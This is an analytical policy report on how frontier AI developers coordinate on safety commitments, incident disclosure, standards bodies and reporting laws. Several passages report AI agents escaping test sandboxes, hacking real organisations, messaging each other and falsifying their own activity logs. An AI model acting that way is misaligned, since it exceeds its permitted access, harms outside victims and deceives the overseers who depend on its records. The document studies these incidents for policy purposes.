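Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, point out that the companies that signed were already taking some of these measures or had already promised them. Signing therefore gave rivals little evidence that a company would do something expensive. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on technology and society, says in the article that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race would reduce the risks.

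The participants also disagreed about how much the Accord had settled. Zuckerberg and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, both called it a start, while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the job as done, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The signing made the six companies' participation common knowledge, but it did not show how thorough an audit each company had in mind, or whether the rest would keep complying if one stopped.

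The Accord also contributes little directly to shared incident reporting. Under all four layers, people report to their own company's managers and board. A developer could fully comply without telling a rival about a failure, unless the companies use their regular meetings to share such information.

Over the following weeks, Trump appointed a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which formally began work on 15 October with a working group on the Accord. One of its leaders was to build a system for developers to warn the government early about security breaches and similar problems, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The task force told companies that it would not tolerate late notification, though it did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

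On 3 December, the task force met the six signers and they agreed on dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| What each company agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Appoint an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| Publish a timetable for technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
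| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to have independent board members review compliance | End of January 2027 |

The dates improve on the original text, which had none. If a company announces no auditor by the new year, the other five will notice, and each will know that the rest have noticed too. The last promise is the weakest, because in the White House statement that The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes, the companies only "will aim" to have the committee meet. The audits themselves have no deadline, so a company could hire an auditor in December and receive the findings years later.

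Microsoft and Amazon, which did not sign the Accord, provide a rough comparison. If the six signers appoint auditors on time and these two do not, the Accord may have made a difference, though the companies that chose to sign may already have been planning audits. If all eight appoint auditors on time, the more likely causes are pressure from customers and the government, or the summer's break-ins.

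In August 2026, the White House, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others reviewed a framework for testing new models, but the White House declined to publish it, according to Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Companies that discussed the framework together can have common knowledge of it, but developers outside the group can't adopt the same standard, and the public can't tell whether anyone is breaking it.

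### Willingness to slow down if others do

Slowing down is harder for AI developers than adopting audits and safety policies. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter about the pace of AI development. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warns that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signers ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to pace AI development deliberately.

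The number of signers had risen from more than a thousand to 1,324 by the time Willison (2026) counted them in early August. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they included senior people as well as ordinary staff. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed, and so did Kaplan, who had explained five months earlier why Anthropic would no longer promise to pause alone.

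John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the letter and wrote that it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". He was probably right. Before the letter, a worried researcher at OpenAI could guess that people at Anthropic shared her concern. Afterwards, signers at each company could see the names of those at the other.

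The employees' letter made it common knowledge that many people inside these companies want the option of slowing down, but employees can't commit their employers, and the letter left open what company boards would do. OpenAI went further in a company statement, reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. It said that it expects the world may at some point need to pace AI development, and that it hopes to contribute to government-led work on tools for doing so. It did not promise to slow down under any particular conditions.

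At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every other company and country paused too, and he said he thought so. Amodei said at the same meeting that he would prefer a slower pace but that rival countries were building the same technology. He added that he was confident he and Hassabis could work something out if China could not get advanced chips.

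Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. If Hassabis and Amodei meant what they said, it is an assurance game instead, because both spoke of stopping if the others did. Their statements are limited evidence, since a leader who planned to race ahead while others paused would also have reason to give the same answer.

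Their conditions also depend on developers who were not there. Hassabis's threshold covers every serious developer in the world, and Amodei's depends on what China can build. Six American companies could have common knowledge of one another's willingness to slow down and still not do it, because each would need more developers to be willing. Such public statements can even discourage action by showing everyone how much would have to happen first.

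The government whose help the letter requested was not eager either. On the day of the Accord, Trump promised never to stifle AI, as Rugaber and colleagues report. The United States and China had agreed the week before to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump played down wider cooperation on the grounds that America was ahead.

Companies have nevertheless paused on their own for short periods. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face incident had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios. In late September OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model because of safety concerns. Altman told a television interviewer the next day that pacing the company's progress sometimes meant not training a model, Rugaber and colleagues report. OpenAI did not wait for a rival to do the same in either case. A company that has just lost control of a model protects itself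 from a second disaster by stopping to find out why, whatever its rivals do. A short pause also sets it back far less than falling a year behind would.

A longer slowdown would require each company to know that the others had slowed. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, discussing the letter, likewise says that companies and countries need a way to verify that everyone is keeping to a collective slowdown. A rival can see whether a company has published a policy or hired an auditor, but it can't see an unannounced training run inside a data centre. Even a sincere promise to stop if the others stop may therefore never take effect.

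## How AI developers came to share and disclose incidents

AI developers first shared safety information privately. Three years later, in the summer of 2026, several began publishing reports of break-ins by their own models within weeks of each other. Rivals can check a published incident report more easily than a promise to slow down, because anyone can read it and the victim can dispute it.

### Private sharing in the Frontier Model Forum

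Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, partly to set up secure ways for companies and governments to share information about AI risks. The members did not sign an information-sharing agreement until March 2025. According to its announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum had spent the previous year working out with the companies' experts and lawyers what members could share and what legal protection they needed.

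The Forum also tried sharing on a small scale. Anthropic had published several jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards, and OpenAI had published reports on people misusing its models. The Forum helped notify researchers at the other firms. The companies gave up little in these trials, since they were publishing the material anyway.

The Forum gives examples of the three kinds of information that the agreement covers:

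- **Flaws in models**, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data.
- **Threats to models**, such as the methods of people who try to steal or tamper with them.
- **Dangerous capabilities**, such as help with biological weapons, skill at hacking, or the ability to act without human direction.

None of the examples is an accident in which a developer's own model harms somebody, so a member could share jailbreaks every week and never mention a break-in by its own model. Each member knows that the others signed the same agreement, but not how much they will share.

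According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, members had shared the information the agreement covers, and the Forum had used the arrangement to develop guidance on how models should answer questions that could help either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. The update does not give the number of reports or name the contributors, so outsiders cannot tell whether one or two of the six members supplied nearly everything, as a few participants did in the federal exchange for cyber threats. Unlike the jailbreaks themselves, a count of them would not help attackers if published.

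The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, concluded in late 2025 that it was unclear how members were using the agreement. It also found no public information about procedures for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

The Institute saw no public evidence that xAI, which is not a Forum member, regularly shared information about failures with other companies. Chinese rules require DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) to report unlawful content and misuse to the authorities. Those rules cover content more than accidents, and competitors learn from the reports only if the authorities share the lessons with them.

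Developers' public reports mostly covered other people's misconduct. OpenAI has published reports on the misuse of its models since February 2024. Google published one in January 2025, and Anthropic followed in March. These staggered dates are consistent with spread by contact, but hackers and scammers were targeting all three companies' models, so each company may have had its own reason to publish. These reports showed the companies catching outsiders, whereas in the summer of 2026 they had to decide whether to publish reports of intrusions by their own models.

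### The disclosures of summer 2026

During cybersecurity tests, models from several developers got onto the open internet and attacked real organisations. The table shows who made this public and how long each took after finding out.

| Date in 2026 | Who went public | How it found out | Time until it went public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face, as the victim | Its own monitoring | A few days |
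| 21 July | OpenAI | Its own security alert | Two days |
| 30 July | Anthropic | A search of its test records | Six days |
| 4 August | UK AI Security Institute | Its own monitoring | Seven days |
| 4 August | OpenAI, about a separate case | Notice from Irregular | Six days |
| 5 August | Meta | Notice from Irregular | About a week |
| September | Anthropic, about a fourth case | A wider search, in August | Days or weeks |
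| 18 September | Google | Notice from Irregular | About seven weeks |

The sequence began when Hugging Face announced in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not yet know which model was responsible. Users needed to know about the break-in so they could replace their access tokens, which the company advised them to do.

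According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company traced a security alert on 19 July to its own agents and linked them to the Hugging Face incident the next day. It told Hugging Face and publicly disclosed its involvement on 21 July. The alert came from OpenAI's own monitoring, but Hugging Face's announcement probably made the link easier to identify.

OpenAI could have found out much sooner. In late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, one of its teams noticed agents leaving messages for each other and getting unauthorised internet access. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant the team's findings were. An agreement with rivals would not have produced an early warning, because the people who could have sent it did not understand what had happened.

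Anthropic's report is the clearest case of one disclosure leading to another. Anthropic says it began its review because of OpenAI's announcement, and commends OpenAI for publishing. It started the review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The incidents involved only six of the 141,006 test runs, so Anthropic was unlikely to find them by chance. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed that the test machines were connected to the internet.

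Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular notified OpenAI two days later. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* quotes an Irregular spokesperson welcoming Anthropic's "collaboration and transparency". Irregular left it to its other clients to announce their own cases.

On 4 August UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, disclosed an incident of its own. In ten of 122 runs of one test, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. The cause differed from the fault at Irregular. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, the Institute had deliberately given the models internet access and had not told them to stay off it.

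The Institute said that the incident "warrants scrutiny, transparency, and action", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. As a public body, it had no customers to lose by admitting a mistake. Its report named the developers, and 17 of the 19 actions it listed came from an Anthropic model. When a public body tests a company's models, the company can't decide alone whether an incident becomes public. OpenAI published its own account of the Institute's case and the Irregular case on the same day.

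Meta confirmed its incident after a leak. The Information was the first to report it, according to Osmonbekov's *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Meta made its statement on 5 August, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Meta told Maundrill that it had learned of the incident from Irregular and would publish a full retrospective once it had the facts (*Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*, 2026).

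Google was the last to disclose, on 18 September. Irregular's acknowledgement of the shared fault did not cover Microsoft, xAI or the Chinese developers. This is weak evidence about whether they have had similar incidents, because outsiders cannot tell a company that searched its records and found nothing from one that never searched.

Searching thoroughly for incidents also takes a lot of work, and few developers could afford to do it on Anthropic's scale. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the company scanned about 481 million transcripts and picked out 9.2 million for closer review to find a fourth case. The case dated from January, and Anthropic published it in September.

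### Why the companies went public

OpenAI's example almost certainly caused Anthropic's search. The fault had gone unnoticed for months, and Anthropic found it within two days of looking. There is less evidence that the example spread further. On 30 July, Anthropic publicly urged other developers to check their tests, but Irregular had notified OpenAI of its second case the day before, so the appeal can't explain how OpenAI learned of it. Meta also credited Irregular rather than a search of its own.

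The shared supplier therefore explains much of why some organizations had incidents to disclose, although Irregular had no part in OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face or in the British institute's incident. The timing of the disclosures must have another explanation, because OpenAI, Meta and Google all heard from Irregular in late July, but Google went public more than six weeks after the other two.

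Fear of exposure could account for some of the difference. By the time OpenAI identified its agents, Hugging Face had hired forensic specialists and gone to the police, so OpenAI could not count on staying anonymous. Anthropic's report then named Irregular, which gave journalists a reason to ask about Irregular's other clients, and Meta spoke only after a news outlet had the story.

Anthropic was under less pressure. The two victims it managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins, so it could probably have kept quiet for some time. It gave up that option when it contacted them, three days before it published its report. Fear of exposure may have affected when Anthropic published, but it does not explain well why the company told the victims.

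Legal duties probably had less direct influence. Companies that have signed the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for AI must report serious incidents to the authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. The code does not require them to tell the public or their rivals. However, a company that must report an incident may prefer to publish its own account before the news gets out.

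The reports also suggest that disclosure became easier once others had done it. Anthropic pointed out that OpenAI's models had used a previously unknown flaw to escape, whereas its own had simply found an open connection. Meta said its incident was similar to those other companies had already reported. OpenAI had no such comparison to offer on 21 July. In the threshold model, this means that a developer loses less by reporting as more developers report.

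Google's delay doesn't fit that account well. By 5 August it could see that three competitors had disclosed break-ins. Two had been affected by the same supplier's fault, and OpenAI by both that fault and a separate escape. If only the number of other disclosures mattered, Google would have gone public in August unless its threshold was higher than three. It may also have needed longer to investigate, or seen no advantage in disclosing when public attention was already fading.

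### Whether one wave makes a norm

By the summer of 2026, developers had some grounds for both expectations in Bicchieri's definition of a norm. They could expect that enough of the others would disclose, and that the others expected them to disclose too. Four competitors had disclosed an incident. Anthropic had praised one rival for publishing and urged the rest to look for similar failures, which came close to stating what it expected of them. The Next Web reports that Anthropic also committed to publishing such assessments regularly.

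In September OpenAI asked Congress to require prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls. A developer that is willing to report if its rivals do has good reason to want such a law, because it would no longer risk being the only one to report. But a developer that wanted to look responsible could make the same request without expecting Congress to act.

Most of these disclosures also concerned a shared testing fault, which is the easiest kind of failure to report. None of this shows that a developer would voluntarily report a failure that was its own fault, that nobody else knew about, and that could lead to a lawsuit.

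The companies' reports may also be incomplete. On 28 July OpenAI (2026) said that its models had used accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident, and a few accounts in other tests. OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August, along with an independent report by METR and the AI safety research group Redwood Research. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, still found matters that OpenAI had not disclosed. The Next Web later reported that researchers had traced OpenAI's agents to at least ten sites the company had not mentioned. If rivals can't tell how much a report leaves out, they learn less about what the others are willing to disclose.

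Public criticism may discourage companies from disclosing future incidents. One security specialist told Maundrill that finding the same problem at several companies meant either a publicity stunt or careless testing. An industry analyst told Osmonbekov that the incidents had damaged trust in these models and would cause trouble with business customers. Any company that had similar incidents but didn't disclose them avoided this criticism.

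A better test would be an incident at a single developer, with no outside witness and no shared supplier. If the developer reported it, and its rivals then reported similar incidents of their own, the case for a norm would be much stronger. New laws may make this test harder to run, because a report required by law doesn't show what the company would have done without it. *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (Mills, 2026) reports that Australia plans to require rapid incident reporting after an OpenAI agent got into a government health statistics portal in June 2026.

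### The planned standards body

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were meanwhile discussing rules that would apply to all three. According to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed an American-led standards body on 14 July, two days before Hugging Face announced the break-in. He wanted to model it on FINRA, the brokerage firms' self-regulator.

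The three companies originally wanted the government to take part. The White House drafted an executive order, but Stan reports that it failed to win enough support inside the administration. In *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李 blames public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it got more involved.

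On 15 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been talking to Anthropic and Google for several weeks, so the talks probably began in August or early September, during or just after the main wave of disclosures. The break-ins made Hassabis's proposal more urgent, though they can't have inspired it.

Lehane also said the companies did not need an exemption from competition law to cooperate on safety, Claims Journal reports. Two senators had proposed a narrow exemption that would cover information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data.

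The provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. 李 describes four planned tasks:

- supporting outside tests of models before release
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- turning the developers' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices
- certifying independent auditors

The reporting rules could make a developer's silence about incidents easier to interpret. At present, each developer decides what counts as an incident and how soon to report it. OpenAI's team saw unauthorised internet access in late May. If a common rule had required members to report any such access within a week, the other members might have known to check their own test environments in early June. That would still have depended on OpenAI's staff recognising the problem and telling the people responsible for reporting it.

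FINRA is a hard model to copy. American law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to join it, a government agency supervises it, and it can fine its members or expel them from the industry. The AI companies plan to do without government oversight, and Stan reports that they have not said what enforcement powers their body would have. Without such powers, it might turn out more like the chemical industry's Responsible Care.

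Membership is also unsettled. Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download, are not expected to be in the first round of evaluations, though the standards could apply to them later if their models become capable enough. Some people in the industry worry that the founders could use the standards to keep competitors out. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by creating a new organisation that may not solve the problem.

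Three founders might be too few to bring in the rest. If all six developers have a threshold of 3, as in an earlier example, the founders would need a fourth to start with them. If some of the others have lower thresholds, three large companies reporting under the same public rules could be enough.

By early December the three companies had apparently not yet launched the body, which they had planned for around the turn of the year. They have also agreed with the White House to appoint outside auditors by the end of the month, so they may have to choose auditors before the body that is supposed to certify them exists.

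## Ways to make a commitment mutual and known to be mutual

A developer may stay silent about its safety failures because it fears being the only one to report, because it doubts that its rivals know it is willing to report, or because it would rather read their reports and publish none of its own. Most remedies solve only one or two of these problems, so the right remedy depends on why developers are silent.

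### Pledges that bind only if enough developers sign

Suppose all six developers have a threshold of 3. As in the earlier model, reporting costs a developer 5 and brings it 2.5 in goodwill, plus 1 for each rival that also reports. A developer that reports alone loses 2.5, so no developer wants to report first.

An industry body now circulates a pledge to report every serious incident. The pledge takes effect only if at least four of the six developers sign, which makes it a conditional commitment.

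| Other developers that sign | Payoff from signing | Payoff from not signing |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | 0, because the pledge lapses | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0, because the pledge lapses |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0, unless it joins later |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0, unless it joins later |

Signing never leaves a developer worse off, because the pledge obliges nobody to report until enough developers have signed. Developers therefore need not fear having to report alone.

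With a pledge, a developer also needs much less confidence in its rivals. Suppose it believes that either all five will report or none will. Without a pledge, it would gain 2.5 by reporting if they all did and lose 2.5 if none did, so it would have to be at least 50% sure that they would. With a pledge that costs only 0.1 in lawyers' time to sign, 4% is enough. But if every developer is certain that the others won't sign, none will, and the pledge fails although all six wanted it.

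The industry body can address doubts about what others know through the way it collects signatures. It can keep them sealed until four developers have signed, then read out the names at a meeting of all six. That way, a developer reveals its willingness to commit only if at least three others have also signed, and the commitment becomes common knowledge as soon as the names are read.

The pledge must also lapse if signers stop keeping it. If only four developers signed and one quietly stops reporting, the other three each lose 0.5 a quarter until they notice. They would notice sooner if each signer issued a quarterly statement listing its incidents or saying it searched and found none. A signer would then have to make a false statement to hide an incident, which is riskier than staying silent.

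A pledge of this kind is an assurance contract. *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) illustrates the limits of such contracts with a town that needs a dike to prevent a flood. A resident who helps build it gains 900 if the others help too, but loses 100 if they don't. A resident who stays at home while the others build gains 950. If the mayor starts work only once enough people turn up, nobody wastes any effort, but a resident can still gain 50 more by staying at home while others build. If the mayor waits until everyone has agreed to help, staying at home means a flood, so each resident has a reason to join.

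Developers face the same temptation if silent rivals learn as much from published reports as the developers who publish them. In the earlier example, a developer lost 3 by reporting, gained 1 in goodwill, and gained 1 from each rival's report. If four of the six developers sign a pledge to report, each signer gains 1 and each outsider gains 4, so every developer would rather be an outsider. If the pledge takes effect only when all six sign, no developer can gain by staying out, and each signer gains 3.

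Requiring everyone's signature makes the pledge fragile, though. If each of six developers independently has a 90% chance of signing, a pledge that needs four signatures succeeds 98% of the time, and one that needs all six succeeds 53% of the time. Once the pledge takes effect, signers are again tempted to hide their own incidents, because they can still read everyone else's reports.

### Paying the signers if a pledge fails

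Tabarrok proposes the *dominant assurance contract* to address pessimism about whether others will sign. Under this contract, an organiser pays everyone who signed if too few people do. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) gives the example of a donor who pledges $80 towards something worth $100 to him. He gains $20 if the project goes ahead and receives a bonus if it doesn't.

A foundation could offer $2 million to each developer that signs the pledge if fewer than four sign. If only reporting developers receive the lessons, signing is better than refusing whatever the others do, so a developer doesn't need to know its rivals' intentions. The payment can be small compared with the cost of a lawsuit, because a developer receives it only if the pledge fails, in which case it doesn't have to report anything.

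If all six developers reason this way, they all sign and the foundation pays nothing. The most it can lose is $6 million, if exactly three sign. This could happen if the foundation overestimates how much developers gain from shared reports. Tabarrok shows that when participants would lose from a successful contract, the stable outcome is one signer fewer than the contract requires. Three developers would collect $2 million each, and the other three would refuse because a fourth signature would commit all four signers to reporting at a loss.

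An organiser that doesn't know how much each participant values the result should therefore expect to pay sometimes. In one of Tabarrok's examples, participants' valuations are spread evenly over a range and the organiser chooses the terms that maximise its profit. With a large group, the contract succeeds only half the time. A foundation that cared about safety rather than profit could choose terms that succeed more often, but it would have no income from the contract to cover its losses.

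According to Cato Unbound, an experiment by Cason and Zubrickas found that these contracts increase the provision of public goods. A forum post, *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, is more sceptical about raising large sums this way, mainly because it is hard to identify many people who value the good above some minimum. That is less of a problem with six well-known companies, but an organiser would still have to guess how much each fears a lawsuit.

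### When two or three companies are enough

In the stalled chain, an agreement between the two developers with a threshold of 2 is enough to bring in everyone. If all six developers have a threshold of 3, the result depends on how many start:

| Founders | Each founder's payoff in the first quarter | What the other developers do next |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.5 | Nothing, because they see only two reporting |
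| 3 | −0.5 | All three join |
| 4 | 0.5 | Both join |

Two founders achieve nothing, however much they trust each other, but three can start at fairly small risk. Each loses 0.5 in the first quarter, then gains 2.5 in each of the next four if the other developers join. If the founders can stop after the first quarter, starting is worthwhile when the chance that the others will join is at least 5%. If they have to continue for all five quarters, the chance must be at least about 21%. The three companies planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI could therefore start without a fourth, if the loss from reporting in a group of three is really this small.

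A small group may prefer to share its reports privately, which reduces the legal and commercial risk but also the goodwill. Suppose privacy lowers the cost of reporting from 5 to 2 and goodwill from 2.5 to 0.5. The threshold then falls from 3 to 2, so three companies are enough. If the cost falls only to 3.5, the threshold stays at 3 and the group needs a fourth member. Privacy helps start a group only if it saves the members more than they lose in goodwill.

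A small group of developers can benefit from sharing incident reports, because members learn from one another's accidents even if the rest of the industry ignores the group. A small group would achieve much less by committing to protect models from theft, because that security depends on the least careful developer.

### A clearing house that only members can use

A clearing house collects reports from its members and passes on the lessons. Sharing those lessons only with members that contribute removes much of the temptation to learn from others' reports without submitting any.

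In the dilemma with a cost of 3, when a developer's five rivals all reported, it gained 5 by staying silent and 3 by reporting. If the clearing house excludes silent developers, they gain nothing. A developer that contributes gains 1 + *m* − 3, where *m* is the number of other contributors, so it breaks even when two others contribute and gains when more do. Exclusion therefore turns the dilemma into an assurance game with a threshold of 2. Three founders can start the clearing house without a loss, and the others then gain by joining. Tabarrok likewise finds that if an organiser can exclude people who don't sign, signing a dominant assurance contract is the best choice for everyone, however many signatures it requires.

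Leaks weaken this effect by raising the threshold. If outsiders pick up more than 60% of the lessons anyway, from news stories or from staff who change jobs, contributing isn't worthwhile even when all five rivals do it, so the dilemma returns.

A member can also stay in the clearing house and hide its own incidents. In a group of six, this raises its payoff for a quarter from 3 to 5. If the others catch it and expel it for a year, it loses 12, so hiding incidents has no expected gain when the chance of getting caught is at least one in six. If the expulsion lasts only one quarter, the chance has to be at least two in three.

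A larger group can also punish cheats more easily. When a group of six expels one member, each remaining member's gain falls from 3 to 2. In a group of three, expelling one would leave the other two losing 1 each, so they might prefer to ignore the cheating. INPO, the nuclear operators' group, had a stronger penalty, since a plant outside it would struggle to get insurance.

Exclusion therefore works only if cheats can be caught. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes that regulator-approved auditors help detect misreporting, and that the law punish developers that misreport negligently or deliberately. Shared evaluators could make the auditors' work much easier. If developers' contracts allowed a firm like Irregular to send the auditor a sealed note of every incident it saw, the auditor could compare the notes with what each member had reported. Otherwise the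 auditor would have to search millions of test transcripts or trust the developer to search them.

Outside checking isn't yet common in the field. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten AI alignment papers and found no independent verification of the main claim in any of them. This was a small pilot, and research papers are usually easier to check than a company's account of an accident.

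The Frontier Model Forum limits its sharing to members, but it has published no rule that members must contribute information to receive it. Such a rule would need an exception for urgent warnings. If a clearing house learns that a common test environment is connected to the internet, not telling a developer that has contributed nothing could lead to another break-in, and the victim would probably be a company outside the industry. The clearing house could send the warning to everyone and reserve the detailed analysis for contributors.

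It also has to specify who should receive what. The Frontier Model Forum warns that vague mandates can leave participants with too many reports of little use to them, while important information goes unused because nobody is responsible for acting on it.

### What competition law allows

American law prohibits companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn agreements to fix prices or divide up customers regardless of any benefits. They usually judge exchanges of information case by case, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. European Union law also prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but it exempts some that improve products or promote technical progress if consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.

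Sharing reports of safety failures is probably one of the less risky ways for competitors to cooperate under competition law. In 2014 the American competition authorities said that properly designed exchanges of cyber-threat information were unlikely to raise concerns, partly because such information is technical and differs from prices or business plans. An incident report could still reveal a launch date, a customer's name or the capabilities of an unreleased model. A clearing house can reduce this risk by having its staff remove such details before members see the report. The Frontier Model Forum says it designed its sharing arrangement to comply with competition law.

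An agreement to slow down is much riskier because it limits what the companies sell, and good intentions may not protect them. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because it amounted to arguing that competition itself was unreasonable. AI developers that agreed to delay their models for safety could face the same objection, unless Congress gave them an exemption or the government imposed the delay.

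The exclusion that makes a clearing house work can cause legal trouble. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Supreme Court held that expelling a member from a purchasing cooperative is generally not automatically illegal, but is more suspect if the group has market power or controls something companies need to compete. Six companies that build most of the leading models should therefore publish their admission rules and admit any developer that meets them. This would also help safety, since more members would give the clearing house more information.

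These limits also affect conditional pledges. Developers can probably agree to report incidents if four of them sign, but a pledge to stop training if four sign would need much more careful legal advice. A law that requires each developer to report separately largely avoids the problem, because the companies don't have to agree on anything.

### Law as a threat and as a focal point

The legal scholar Richard McAdams argues in *The Expressive Powers of Law* (2015) that when people need to coordinate, a law can make one outcome stand out. Each person then follows the law because they expect the others to. This adds to the usual explanation that people obey laws because they fear punishment or think obedience is right.

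For example, two drivers approaching a junction would each like to go first, but both mainly want to avoid a crash. A driver who faces a yield sign expects the other to keep going, so she stops even if no police are around. In a 2005 experiment by McAdams and Janice Nadler, players in a similar game tended to choose the outcome that a third party had pointed out, even when a random spinner had selected it.

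Making a commitment known to be mutual works only when developers want to match what others do. If they do, as in an assurance game, a law with weak penalties can be enough to make them expect one another to report incidents. In a prisoner's dilemma, the penalties have to outweigh what a developer gains by hiding its incidents.

The penalties in the American laws are small. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). California's maximum is also $1 million per violation. For a company with $500 million in yearly revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of that revenue. The laws may therefore have more influence as focal points than as threats, at least for incidents that could cost a company much more in court than the fine.

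The main reporting rules in early December 2026 are:

| Law | Who must report | To whom | How fast | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | The Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay, or 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |

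California and New York require developers to report "critical safety incidents". If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states give the developer only 24 hours to tell an authority that can respond, such as the police. In the text published by the New York State Senate, the usual 72-hour deadline runs from when a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company can't delay reporting by leaving its investigation unfinished.

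The EU's rules cover "serious incidents", such as deaths, serious damage to property and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Its code of practice gives developers two days to report such a disruption and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

Developers that operate in both states will have to meet New York's 72-hour deadline anyway, so it could become the US industry standard without any agreement between companies.

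#### Why California did not require a report about OpenAI's break-in

California's law had been in force for more than six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, yet state officials decided that OpenAI did not have to report it. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why it was hard to fit under the law. There are four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth requires a model to meet several conditions at once:

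- It uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring.
- It does so outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour.
- It does so in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

Arnold and Llerena thought the break-in arguably met the first two conditions. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills but had not designed the test to make them attack a real company. The third condition was the hardest to meet, because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited.

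On 10 August a deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold", the San Francisco news site Mission Local reports. More than two weeks later, METR's investigation found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. This strengthens the case that the incident involved deception, but it doesn't settle whether the incident showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

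Under such a definition, a developer must know how dangerous an incident was before it can decide whether to report it. Arnold and Llerena point out that reports are supposed to produce that information. New York and Illinois use the same definition, though the Illinois law doesn't start until 2027. According to IAPP's *The new frontier*, New York amended its law in March 2026 to align it with California's. Identical wording gives developers one standard to expect of each other, but an incident that falls outside one of these laws will probably fall outside all three.

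#### Why the lessons may not reach other developers

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September 2026, adds that a developer can report an incident without its rivals learning anything. OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the break-in, but the EU rules don't require an independent investigation or require developers to share the lessons routinely with the rest of the industry.

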